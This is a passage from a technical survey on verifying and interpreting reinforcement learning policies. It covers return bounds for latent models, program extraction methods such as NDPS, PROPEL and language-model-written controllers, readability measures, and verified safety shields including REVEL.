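All five errors exceed 1, so the bound gives no guarantee about failure in any of these tasks. To limit the error to one percentage point, L_P would have to be about 0.0001, and even the LunarLander loss is 1,300 times higher. Better models alone would not be enough, because a sampling error of 0.01 in L_P becomes 0.99 when multiplied by 99. Reducing that 0.99 to 0.01 would take about 330 million steps.

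The 2021 paper reports transition losses between 0.2 and 0.6 and describes them as upper limits on the bisimulation distance and the difference in value. But its formula multiplies the losses by γ/(1−γ), which is greater than 1 whenever the discount factor γ is above one half.

The latent models may still be much better than the bound suggests. Delgrange and colleagues also compared each distilled policy's return in the real environment with its return in the latent model. The differences ranged from 0.04 to 4.3, where returns can range from −50 to 50. This evidence comes from simulation and concerns return, not failure.

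### Objections to the premises

The bound averages over the stationary distribution, but the failure values in the table are for the starting state. If each episode lasts 200 steps, the agent spends only about 1/200 of its time at the start, so the gap there could be 200 times the average. Measuring the losses at each step of complete runs from the starting state would avoid this factor. The required sample size is also underestimated, because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its standard form requires independent samples, and consecutive steps of a run depend on each other.

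A related bound compares two real states that share a latent state. It divides by the probability of visiting each real state, so it is weak for rarely visited ones. In a continuous environment, a single state usually has probability zero, so the bound gives no information about it.

A stationary distribution is also specific to one policy in one environment. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls current estimates of the model's error "conservative and often static". In one example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The latent model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimate as the robot collects data and treating such routes as uncertified until then.

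The return bound also requires smoothness, meaning that rewards and transition probabilities differ by only a limited amount between latent states. A finite latent model always meets this condition, and an algorithm can compute the limits efficiently, but they can be large. If two latent states lead to entirely different next states, K can grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ). The return bound then grows with 1/(1−γ)², as the worst-case bound for distillation does. The bound on failure probability does not depend on K.

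Discounting may be the hardest premise to accept for safety. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 counts for only 0.13, so the cart-pole value of 0.032 is compatible with 24% of runs failing at that step. In the other four tasks, the checker counts a failure only when the episode ends, where discounting reduces it most. Raising γ towards 1 brings the value closer to the true probability but makes the bound grow without limit. Lowering γ tightens the bound but moves the value away from the true probability. With γ = 0.5, the factor is 1 and the bound adds only L_P, but a failure at step 10 counts for less than 0.001.

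### Later versions

In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) no longer need a teacher, because they train the latent policy directly while improving the latent model. They also divide a large environment into rooms and train a policy to leave each room by a given exit without hitting moving obstacles. A planner then uses the success probabilities from the latent models to choose which exit to take.

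On a large grid, a standard reinforcement learning method never learned to reach the target, even with extra rewards to guide it. The combined controller reached it with high probability, and its success rate was close to the model's prediction. Dividing the task should also help with discounting, because a short task allows a lower γ without reducing the weight of late failures to almost nothing. With γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies L_P by 9 instead of 99.

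*Deep SPI* (2025) uses the same kind of losses during training. It limits how much each update can change the policy and proves that the return keeps improving under this limit. On Atari games, the resulting algorithm was competitive with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and often better. The theory covers only return, and the paper leaves its use for proving safety to future work.

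## Extracting richer programs, and whether people can read them

A decision tree with a fixed action at each leaf is a simple program. It can't remember earlier measurements or produce a smoothly varying force, and controllers that engineers write by hand often do both. Researchers have built methods that extract richer programs, with formulas, memory and named conditions. These programs are harder to search for because there are far more of them, and a small edit to one can change its return abruptly. A trained network makes the search easier because it supplies an action for any state. The search can then compare a candidate's actions with the network's at each step, instead of judging the candidate only by its return over a whole run.

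### Searching for a program close to a network

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) and tested it on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. At every step, the program NDPS finds receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering.

The researchers supply a template that fixes the general form of the program. For TORCS, the template is a set of if-then-else tests that choose between proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, a standard type of feedback controller. Each PID controller has a target value for one sensor and outputs a weighted sum of the current error (the target minus the reading), the sum of recent errors, and the latest change in the reading. The template does not specify the tests, sensors, targets or weights.

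One accelerator program that NDPS found uses only two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and position on the track:

acceleration = 3.97 · (current error) + 0.01 · (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 · (previous reading − current reading)

The target engine speed is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line (on a scale from −1 to 1) and 0.40 elsewhere. If the engine speed reading holds steady at 0.42, the acceleration is about 0.08 on the centre line and −0.08 away from it.

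The search has five steps:

1. Train a network by reinforcement learning, drive one lap with it, and record the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. Build several programs that fit the template and imitate these actions. Race each of them and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Race the current program for one lap, and add the situations it meets to the data, together with the actions the network would have taken there.
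4. List program forms similar to the current one, shorter ones first, and tune the numbers in each to bring its outputs as close as possible to the network's.
5. Make the closest program the current one and measure its reward. Go back to step 3 until the reward stops improving, then keep the previous program.

Step 3 follows DAgger. When Verma and colleagues removed this step, the search never found a program that could finish a lap. The table gives average lap times, and "none" means that 12 hours of search produced no program that could finish.

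| Controller | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS, no if-then-else tests | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without a network | 2:07.09 | None |
| NDPS, no states from the program's own laps | None | None |
| NDPS, no template | None | None |

The NDPS program was 13% slower than the network on the first track and 45% slower on the second. However, it finished all four tracks that neither controller had trained on, while the network crashed on all four. The program's steering also varied less than a third as much as the network's. Verma and colleagues attribute these advantages to the template, which excludes erratic policies.

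Verma and colleagues also proved two properties of the accelerator program. The first is smoothness. If the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total over the last few steps, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The formula is short enough to check this by hand. Switching between the two targets changes the output by at most 0.04 × (3.97 + 5 × 0.01), or about 0.16. The changes in the readings add at most 0.006 × (3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79), or about 0.32, for a total of about 0.48. The second property is that the acceleration always lies between −54.53 and 53.03. They concede that this isn't very useful, because the simulator clips the actions.

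Both properties concern only the program, so proving them requires no model of the car or the track. Neither implies that the car stays on the road, and the only evidence that it does comes from test races.

### Alternating between a network and a program

NDPS copies a fixed network, so a bad network leads to a bad program. Even with a good network, the program closest to it may not be the best program that fits the template. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both problems with PROPEL, which repeats two steps:

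1. In the gradient step, keep the program π fixed and add a small correction from a network f, so that the action in state s is π(s) + λf(s), where λ is a small positive number. Train f by reinforcement learning to reduce the expected cost of the combined policy.
2. In the projection step, search for a program that imitates the combined policy, using a DAgger-style loop. This program replaces π, and the next round starts with a new network.

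Programs often have no usable gradient, so PROPEL takes the gradient step in a larger space of policies that mix programs and networks, then projects the result back to a program by imitation. Each network only has to improve on the current program, and the policy to be imitated is already close to that program.

Verma and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, which is how much worse the programs are than the best program π* in the class. If J is the expected cost and π₁, …, π_T are the programs from T rounds, then in expectation

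average of J(πₜ) − J(π*) ≤ C · (σ · √(1/T + ε) + β).

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β bounds their systematic error, ε bounds how far each projection is from the best possible one, and C is a constant. With ε = 0.01, the square root falls from 0.33 after 10 rounds to 0.10 after 10,000, and more rounds barely reduce it. Projection errors therefore limit how good the programs get, but they don't accumulate from round to round.

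The bound depends on assumptions that rarely hold in practice. The cost has to be convex, meaning the cost of averaging two policies' actions is never more than the average of their costs. Driving violates this because passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right can both be safe, but the average of the two steers straight into it. The set of programs also has to be convex. Verma and colleagues note that choosing randomly between programs would achieve this, but PROPEL returns a single program. The bound also covers the average over all rounds, whereas PROPEL returns the last program. In the worst case, σ can grow exponentially with the task's length.

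The experiments used five TORCS tracks and 25 training runs per method. Each entry gives the median lap time in seconds, followed by the share of runs that crashed. "Crash" means that more than half of the runs crashed.

| Controller | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| Network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | Crash (68%) | Crash (92%) |
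| NDPS program | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | Crash (68%) | Crash (92%) |
| VIPER tree | 84 (24%) | 88 (28%) | 111 (40%) | Crash (68%) | Crash (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

The NDPS programs and VIPER trees crashed exactly as often as the networks they copied. PROPEL's programs and trees crashed less often on every track, and on the two hardest tracks they were the only learned controllers that usually finished. Part of the improvement comes from PROPEL's starting point, the slow hand-written program in the first row, which never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it also failed on several tracks.

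They then tried each controller on the four tracks it hadn't trained on. The PROPEL program usually finished in 10 of the 20 pairs of training and test tracks, and the network in 2. The regret bound doesn't cover new tracks or rule out crashes on the training track. Verma and colleagues used the solver Z3 to prove a smoothness property of a finished PROPEL program, which took half a second. Like the properties they proved for NDPS, it doesn't show that the car stays on the road. REVEL, a later method covered in the next section, adds safety proofs to the alternation.

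### Language models as program writers

Large language models can write and revise a controller without a network to imitate. *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) tests this on 27 standard control tasks, including Pong, cart-pole and several simulated walking robots. The language model starts with a working but unoptimised program. It proposes a revision, runs it in the simulator, and keeps it only if the score improves. After the last revision, the researchers score the final program on a fresh set of random starts, so that luck during development doesn't inflate the result.

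On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting programs had a mean score of 0.204. The best language model, Claude Opus 5, raised the mean to 0.728, compared with 0.656 for networks trained with PPO. Most of the advantage came from tasks with a fixed list of actions (0.864 against 0.733), while scores were closer on tasks with continuous actions (0.633 against 0.603). PPO had one training run per task and at most a million steps, so longer training might narrow the gap. The programs took 23 hours to develop, compared with about 5 for PPO, but they then ran on an ordinary processor without calling the language model.

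Zheng and colleagues also compared edits to a program's structure with edits to its numbers. Structural edits improved the program in 33% of attempts, and edits to numbers did so in 35%. But the median successful structural edit produced 9.3% of the total improvement in its run, compared with 1.4% for the median successful edit to numbers.

In Program Distillation, the language model contributes knowledge and code, not an action for every state. Despite its name, the method doesn't copy a policy, so there is no agreement rate to measure and the return bounds for distillation don't apply. Zheng and colleagues scored the programs but did not prove anything about them.

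In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) also had a language model write controllers in Python. For Atari games, the program receives the position, size and velocity of each object. After each game, the language model revises the program based on what happened. In Pong, one early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. The language model changed the target to the height the ball would reach five time steps later, and the score rose from −8 to 18.

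In 72% of the Atari games played, the revised program scored below the best one found so far in that run, so saving the best version was important. On three of six games, the saved programs beat PPO networks trained for 20 million steps, and on most games the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps. However, the reported scores come from the best single game in each run, which can overstate how well a program usually plays.

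For simulated robots, the language model writes a list of useful quantities, such as body posture or the difference between two legs, and a random search finds the weights that turn them into forces. On HalfCheetah, the resulting controller moved the robot 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The simulated humanoid finished 0.44 metres behind its starting point but still earned a return of 473, because the reward includes points for each step it stays upright. Like the perfect cart-pole scores of the trees that were not stable, this return didn't measure the behaviour a user would want.

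Ahmed and colleagues also changed the physics of the game Flappy Bird. The programs still worked without adjustment under four of eight changes, including stronger gravity and narrower gaps. Adjusting the numbers in the programs helped in most remaining cases, but it did not work for reversed gravity, which needs a program with a different structure. These results are scores too, and the paper contains no proofs about the controllers.

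In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) copy neural networks into formulas. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 450,100 random formulas and examples of each formula's inputs and outputs. Given 64 examples of a policy's behaviour, the transformer writes a formula meant to reproduce them. They used it to copy 243 networks that had evolved to control simulated creatures searching for grass on a grid.

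Writing a formula took 0.63 seconds on average. The formulas agreed with the networks more often than those from a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly mutates and combines the best candidates, even when that search had 45 minutes. One formula matched its network in 509 of 512 test cases:

argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age)

The creature moves in whichever of the three directions has the most grass, unless its age, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds all three grass values, in which case it moves down. The formula is easy to read, but readers can't tell from it why an old creature should move down.

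Wang and colleagues proved nothing about the formulas and mention verification only as a possibility. They measured the 99% agreement on uniformly random inputs, not on the situations the creatures meet. Those inputs may combine values for a creature's age and the grass around it that rarely occur together, so agreement during its life could be higher or lower than 99%.

### What the program's vocabulary contributes

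The terms available to a program can matter more than its form. Garrido-Merchán showed this with DoorKey, in which an agent must fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. He trained networks on an 8×8 grid, extracted several students from each, and ran all of them on smaller and larger grids without further training.

Some students used coordinates, with tests such as "the agent's column is at least 5". Others used relations between the agent and the objects, such as "facing the key". The table gives typical returns over 15 runs.

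| Policy | Median size | 6×6 | 8×8 (training) | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog program, relations | 9 rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART tree, relations | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER tree, relations | 14 leaves | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART tree, coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 387 leaves | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |
| Network | 12,038 parameters | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |

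The trees that used coordinates scored zero on both new grids, because column 5 means something different when the grid changes size. The trees that used relations transferred just as well as the Prolog program did, so the benefit came from the relations, not from Prolog. The teacher network also transferred, so the coordinate trees lost an ability that it had.

The vocabulary also makes the program look simpler than it is. One of its terms searches the whole grid to find the next move on the shortest path to an object. Garrido-Merchán wrote this search by hand, so the extraction method only had to learn when to head for the key, the door or the goal. On cart-pole, where the state is four measurements with no objects to relate, the rule lists scored about 76 to 79 points below the trees on average.

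These results are measured returns. Garrido-Merchán's exact return certificate covers the two-room grid, not the transfer to other grid sizes. But a short program allows a reader to look for faults directly. One of the DoorKey programs has eight rules, and the first that applies determines the action:

1. If there is a path to the goal, follow it.
2. If facing the key, pick it up.
3. If facing the door and carrying the key, open the door.
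4. If facing the door, try to open it.
5. If there is a path to the key, follow it.
6. If there is a path to the door, follow it.
7. If something blocks the way ahead, turn right.
8. Otherwise, try to open whatever is ahead.

Rule 3 is redundant because rule 4 gives the same action. Rule 4 also appears to be faulty. If the agent faces the locked door before it has the key, it tries the door, nothing happens, and the same rule applies at the next step, so the agent would be stuck. Such positions may be too rare to affect the typical return much, but they are easy to find by reading the rules.

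### Measuring readability

Researchers often assume that a program is readable because of its form. Verma and colleagues describe the NDPS programs as human-readable by construction and write that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". But people can read a formula without knowing what it will do. For example, the accelerator program's three terms are easy to follow, but predicting the car's path from the weight 48.79 would also require a model of the car.

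The most common substitute for an experiment is a count of nodes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, explain why a single count can mislead. Following one decision through a tree means reading only one path, whereas understanding the whole policy means reading every branch. Bastani and colleagues published trees with a wide range of sizes, and the two kinds of effort grow at very different rates:

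| Task | Nodes | Tests in the whole tree | Tests on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 15 | At least 4 |
| Atari Pong, VIPER | 769 | 384 | At least 9 |
| Atari Pong, DAgger | 7,967 | 3,983 | At least 12 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,757 | 4,878 | At least 13 |

A person could memorise the first tree and draw the second on a page. A patient reader could still trace any single decision in the 769-node tree, but would struggle to say what the policy does in general. The same is true of the trees with thousands of nodes, which would need only a few more tests per decision if well balanced.

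Kohler and colleagues measure both kinds of effort without human readers. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as plain Python that performs one operation at a time. Without this step, efficient library code gave policies of the same type nearly the same result even when one was much larger.

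They applied the method to about 40,000 distilled policies. No type of policy offered the best balance of readability and return on every task. Small networks tended to get the highest returns on simple control tasks, and trees tended to get the highest on Atari games. The two measurements also agreed with earlier user studies, which had found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. But a computer takes the same time to test "distance to the key" as to test an unnamed input, even though only the first means anything to a person.

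There is little direct evidence from human studies on whether people can read extracted programs. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) noted that earlier work claimed tree policies were easier to understand but had not tested this on people. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) used the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and concluded that controlled user studies were still needed.

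The existing studies are small. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a study in which 15 people received a tree, a rule list and a simplified network for cart-pole, and had to work out which action each would choose for given inputs. They then rated how easy each policy was to understand and use. This task tests whether people can follow one decision through a small policy, but not whether they can predict a whole run, notice a fault or understand a policy with hundreds of nodes.

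*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) reports a study, which it calls minimal, in which participants saw a robot's camera image and a logic program extracted from the robot's network, then guessed which of two steering angles the robot would choose. They did better than chance in every condition, but the camera image could account for some of this, because a person can often guess which way to steer by looking at the road.

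Evidence about editing is mostly anecdotal. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents INTERPRETER, which distils networks into tree-shaped programs that people are meant to edit. The clearest successful edits are the researchers' repair of the 31-node Pong tree and Claude's four changes to Garrido-Merchán's programs. An exact check confirmed that both worked, but the first was made by experts who had built the system and the second by a language model. A more informative study would ask people who hadn't built the policy to find and fix a known fault, and compare their success across trees, rule lists and formulas of different sizes.

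### Replacing the network or explaining it

An extracted program can replace the network or explain it. NDPS replaces it: Verma and colleagues train a network, use it to find a program, and let the program drive. Because the program is the policy that runs, it describes the policy's behaviour exactly, and any proof about the program covers that policy. The program doesn't need to resemble the network as long as it performs well. The drawback is that extraction can lose performance, such as the 49 seconds per lap lost on Aalborg.

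When a program serves as an explanation, the network stays in control and the program describes the network's behavior. This keeps the network's performance, and the program can be simpler because it doesn't have to select actions. An engineer might use the program to see which inputs seem to matter, or to choose situations for testing the network.

The main objection is that the program may misdescribe the network. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) count an explanation as a failure when the extracted policy's decision differs from the network's. On one task in the strategy game StarCraft II, the success rate of VIPER's explanations fell to about 40%.

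Liu and colleagues blame VIPER's objective, which gives little weight to disagreements that hardly affect return. That objective suits a tree meant to replace the network, but someone who asks why the network turned left gets a wrong answer from a tree that would have turned right, even if both moves were equally good. They add a penalty for differing from the network, and report closer agreement with it and better play than earlier methods on three StarCraft II tasks.

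Editing a program can make it a better replacement for a network but a worse explanation of it. Garrido-Merchán's edits to programs extracted from undertrained networks raised the programs' return but also increased their disagreement with the networks. On the DoorKey training grid, the Prolog program and the relational trees all worked as replacements, but the trees described the network's choices more accurately, agreeing with it in about 99% of states, compared with about 91% for the Prolog program.

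An explanation also has to match the network in the states that the network reaches, whereas a replacement has to work in the states that it reaches itself, which is where DAgger trains it. Even high average agreement may not be enough for an explanation, because an average mostly reflects ordinary situations and people are most likely to want an explanation after something unusual has happened.

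The system can easily catch some of these failures by comparing the two actions whenever someone asks for an explanation, and withholding the explanation if they differ. But two policies can choose the same action for different reasons. Suppose a network turns on the heating whenever it is dark, and in the data every night is cold and every day is warm. The rule "heat when it is cold" agrees with the network on all the data but describes it wrongly. On a warm night, the network would turn on the heating and the rule would not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that matching outputs do not establish that two systems work the same way. An engineer can test for such differences by changing one input at a time, such as the light level, and checking whether the network and the program still agree. A more direct approach is to recover the program from the network's weights, which a later section covers.

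## Keeping the network and adding a verified shield

Once verified, an extracted program can also act as a shield for the network it came from. The network stays in control, and the program takes over whenever the network's next action could lead to danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea to reinforcement learning. The proof covers only the program, but it can establish that the combined system is safe however often the network and the program disagree.

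The thermostat network leaves the heater off between 19.0 and 19.2 degrees, but a shield can keep the room from falling below 19 without repairing the network. Before each action, the shield predicts the next temperature and checks that it is within the 20-degree rule's inductive invariant, the range from 19 to 21 degrees. At 19.1 degrees, the network's action cools the room to 19.0, which is still in the range, so the shield allows it. At 19.0, the same action would cool the room to 18.9, so the shield uses the rule instead, which turns the heater on.

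When a system has finitely many states, a computer can find the largest possible invariant by working backwards from the unsafe ones. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a procedure that first marks the unsafe states as dangerous, then repeatedly marks every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move into a dangerous state. The unmarked states form the invariant, and the shield allows any action that is sure to keep the system among them. A pendulum or a car has infinitely many states, so its invariant has to be a formula.

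### A simple program and its invariant

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) build shields for such systems in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. In their main example, a network keeps a pendulum upright by pushing it according to the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright, moving at no more than 20 degrees per second. It counts as fallen if it tilts 90 degrees from upright or its speed reaches 90 degrees per second.

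They first fit a program that is a weighted sum of the two measurements. The search changes both weights slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs both versions, and moves towards the better one. The score falls with the distance from the network's actions and falls sharply in unsafe states. The result is

push = −12.05 · angle − 5.87 · angular velocity.

At an angle of 0.1 radians and a velocity of 0.2 radians per second, the push is −1.205 − 1.174, or about −2.38, which drives the pendulum back towards upright. The program must be safe and resemble the network, but it doesn't need to balance the pendulum as well as the network does.

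To prove that it is safe, Zhu and colleagues look for a barrier certificate, which is a function E that meets three conditions:

1. E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state s.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state s.
3. E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one step.

A run starts with E at or below zero, and E never rises, so the run can't reach an unsafe state. The states with E ≤ 0 form the inductive invariant. For the pendulum, E is a degree-4 polynomial in the two measurements, with 15 unknown coefficients. A sum-of-squares solver searches for coefficients that satisfy all three conditions.

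The third condition is stricter than an invariant requires. For the thermostat rule, (temperature − 20)² − 1 is at most zero exactly when the temperature is between 19 and 21 degrees. That range is an invariant, but this polynomial rises from −1 to −0.99 when the room cools from 20 to 19.9, which the condition forbids. The stricter condition is useful because the average of any two valid polynomials is also valid, so an efficient convex solver can find one.

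If the solver finds no invariant, the program may still be safe, because a polynomial of higher degree might work. In one test on the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours, but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. Raising the degree to 8 reduced interventions by a quarter, since the invariant ruled out fewer safe states. But higher-degree polynomials take longer to evaluate at run time. On a self-driving task, degree 8 raised the shield's overhead from 7% to 27%.

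### Splitting the starting states when a proof fails

A single weighted sum may not be provably safe from every start. Zhu and colleagues then build a program with several branches, using counterexample-guided synthesis, a loop in which each failed proof determines what to try next:

1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers yet.
2. Fit a program for the starting states around it, and look for an invariant.
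3. If there is none, halve the size of the region and try again.
4. If there is one, store the program with its invariant. Return to step 1 until the invariants together cover every starting state.

A counterexample here is a starting state that the proof doesn't cover, though it may not lead to failure. On an oscillator with position x and velocity y, the first program was 0.39x − 1.41y. At x = 2.249 and y = 2, its polynomial is about 1,129, so its invariant doesn't cover that state. The loop added a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, whose polynomial is about −164 there. The final program uses the first formula wherever the first polynomial is at most zero, uses the second formula wherever only the second polynomial is at most zero, and otherwise aborts. Together, the two invariants cover all the starting states.

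The loop has no limit on how small the regions can get, so it may never finish, but it finished on all 15 benchmarks in 41 seconds to 20 minutes.

### How the shielded networks performed

At run time, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies inside one of the invariants, the shield uses the network's action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action. On the pendulum with the 90-degree limits, the shield never had to use the program's action.

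Zhu and colleagues then tightened both limits to 30 degrees and synthesised a new program and invariant without changing the network. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, the unshielded network entered the unsafe region 41 times, while the shielded network never did. The program intervened in 414 of the 5 million decisions, or 0.008%.

In the main comparison, unshielded networks failed on eight of the 15 benchmarks, and the shields prevented all the failures. The pendulum in this table has an angle limit of 23 degrees. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to settle.

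| System | Variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Overhead | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375 | 644 |
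| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Filtered oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

On all 15 benchmarks, the shielded network settled faster than the program alone, which is why the network is kept. The shield added a median of 5.2% to the running time. Interventions can far outnumber failures because the network may output another unsafe action right after a correction, as it did in the 8-car platoon. In the filtered oscillator, 74% of interventions stopped an unsafe decision and the rest were unnecessary.

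A shield is also quicker to replace than a network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, the old network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. They synthesised a shield for the heavier pendulum in under ten minutes, whereas training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes.

### The safety argument and its four premises

The argument for the shielded network goes step by step through a run. The run starts inside the invariant. At each step, the network acts only if the predicted next state is inside. Otherwise the program acts, and the proof shows that its action keeps the state inside. No unsafe state is inside, so the run never reaches one. The argument doesn't mention the network's weights or its agreement rate with the program, so it applies equally to a network too large to verify. It does depend on four premises:

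1. The environment model is right.
2. The shield can predict the next state.
3. The run starts inside the invariant.
4. The program's action takes effect in time.

Zhu and colleagues' model approximates the physics by replacing functions such as sine with polynomials and advancing time in steps of 0.01 seconds, as if the rate of change were constant during each step. They acknowledge that this can be inaccurate when the equations are highly nonlinear. Their model allows for disturbances within fixed bounds, but they assume that fitting a normal distribution to measurements gives accurate bounds. A normal distribution has no largest value, so a rare gust of wind could exceed any bound chosen this way.

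The shield needs an accurate measurement of the current state to predict the next one. If the thermometer reads 0.1 degrees too high, a room at 19.0 degrees appears to be at 19.1, and the shield lets the network cool it to 18.9. With disturbances, one action can lead to many next states, and the shield has to check all of them.

The solver confirms that the invariants cover every starting state in the specification. But someone might start the system in a different state, or an unexpected push might move it outside the invariants during a run. Zhu and colleagues' program then aborts. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a predefined action for such cases, such as braking or landing, but the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

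The fourth premise can fail because brakes and motors respond with a delay and the check itself takes time. The proof also covers only the states at the end of each step, not the motion in between. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, show how a proof can account for the time between decisions. In their example, a train at position x with speed v must stop before point e. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and at most T seconds pass between decisions. The shield allows acceleration only if

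x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The second and third terms are the distance the train covers while accelerating until the next decision, and the last is its braking distance after that. At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 metre per second squared and T = 1 second, the train may accelerate only if it has at least 241 metres of clear track. Braking at once takes 200 metres. The proof uses the differential equations of motion, so it covers every moment between decisions.

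### Safety without progress

A shield doesn't guarantee that the system achieves its goal. In the shielded thermostat, the network cools the room from 19.1 degrees to 19.0, the rule warms it back to 19.1, and this repeats forever. The room stays safe but never reaches 20 degrees, although the rule alone would take it there.

Zhu and colleagues also mention a version that proves the program stable. That proof wouldn't cover a run in which the network takes most of the actions, because the network could keep the system moving inside the invariant so that it never settles.

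A shield doesn't guarantee the agent's return either. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields commonly replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or with a fixed controller's choice, ignoring the effect on later reward. Their shield simulates safe actions a few steps ahead and uses the results to update the agent's estimates of each action's value. In grid worlds, even a short simulation could identify the best path.

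Shields can also interfere with learning. If the shield replaces an action during training, the learner may credit the resulting reward to the action it had proposed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action the shield substituted. The survey adds that learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one if the shield stays fixed, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP.

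### REVEL: transfer in both directions, with a proof each round

Zhu and colleagues add the shield after training, so it can't prevent accidents during training. A shield built before training can prevent them, but it may be too cautious, and it doesn't improve as the network learns. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems with REVEL, which alternates between networks and programs as PROPEL does, but adds safety proofs.

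REVEL's policy combines a network f, a program g and an invariant φ of that program. In state s, it takes the network's action f(s) if every state that could follow lies in φ, and otherwise takes the program's action g(s). A worst-case model of the environment determines which states could follow. An engineer supplies the first program with its proof, and REVEL then repeats three steps:

1. Lift the program into a network by training f to imitate g.
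2. Improve f by reinforcement learning, with g and φ as its shield.
3. Project the combined policy back to a program by finding a new g that imitates it, proving the new g safe and computing a new φ.

Safety depends only on g and φ, so an imperfect copy in the first step does not compromise it. The second step changes neither g nor φ. Only the third step needs a new proof. That proof concerns a program rather than a network, which matters because leading verifiers of the time failed to verify any network from these benchmarks within half an hour.

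The programs in REVEL are piecewise linear, with a separate weighted sum for each region of states. To refine a program, REVEL splits one region in two and fits a new weighted sum in each part. Before each adjustment to the weights, it finds a range for every weight such that all combinations within those ranges are provably safe. If the adjustment goes outside the ranges, REVEL moves the weights back to the nearest safe combination. It then computes ranges around the new weights, so the weights can gradually move far from their starting values while the program always stays safe.

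The safety guarantee holds in every round, including while the network is still learning, and doesn't depend on how closely any copy matches its teacher. In the experiments, the guarantee is that the combined policy, starting from any state in φ, can't violate the safety property within a fixed number of steps under the worst-case model.

The guarantee about return is only a regret bound. It is PROPEL's bound on the programs' average excess cost, with one new term, L · ζ:

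C · (σ · √(1/T + ε) + β + L · ζ).

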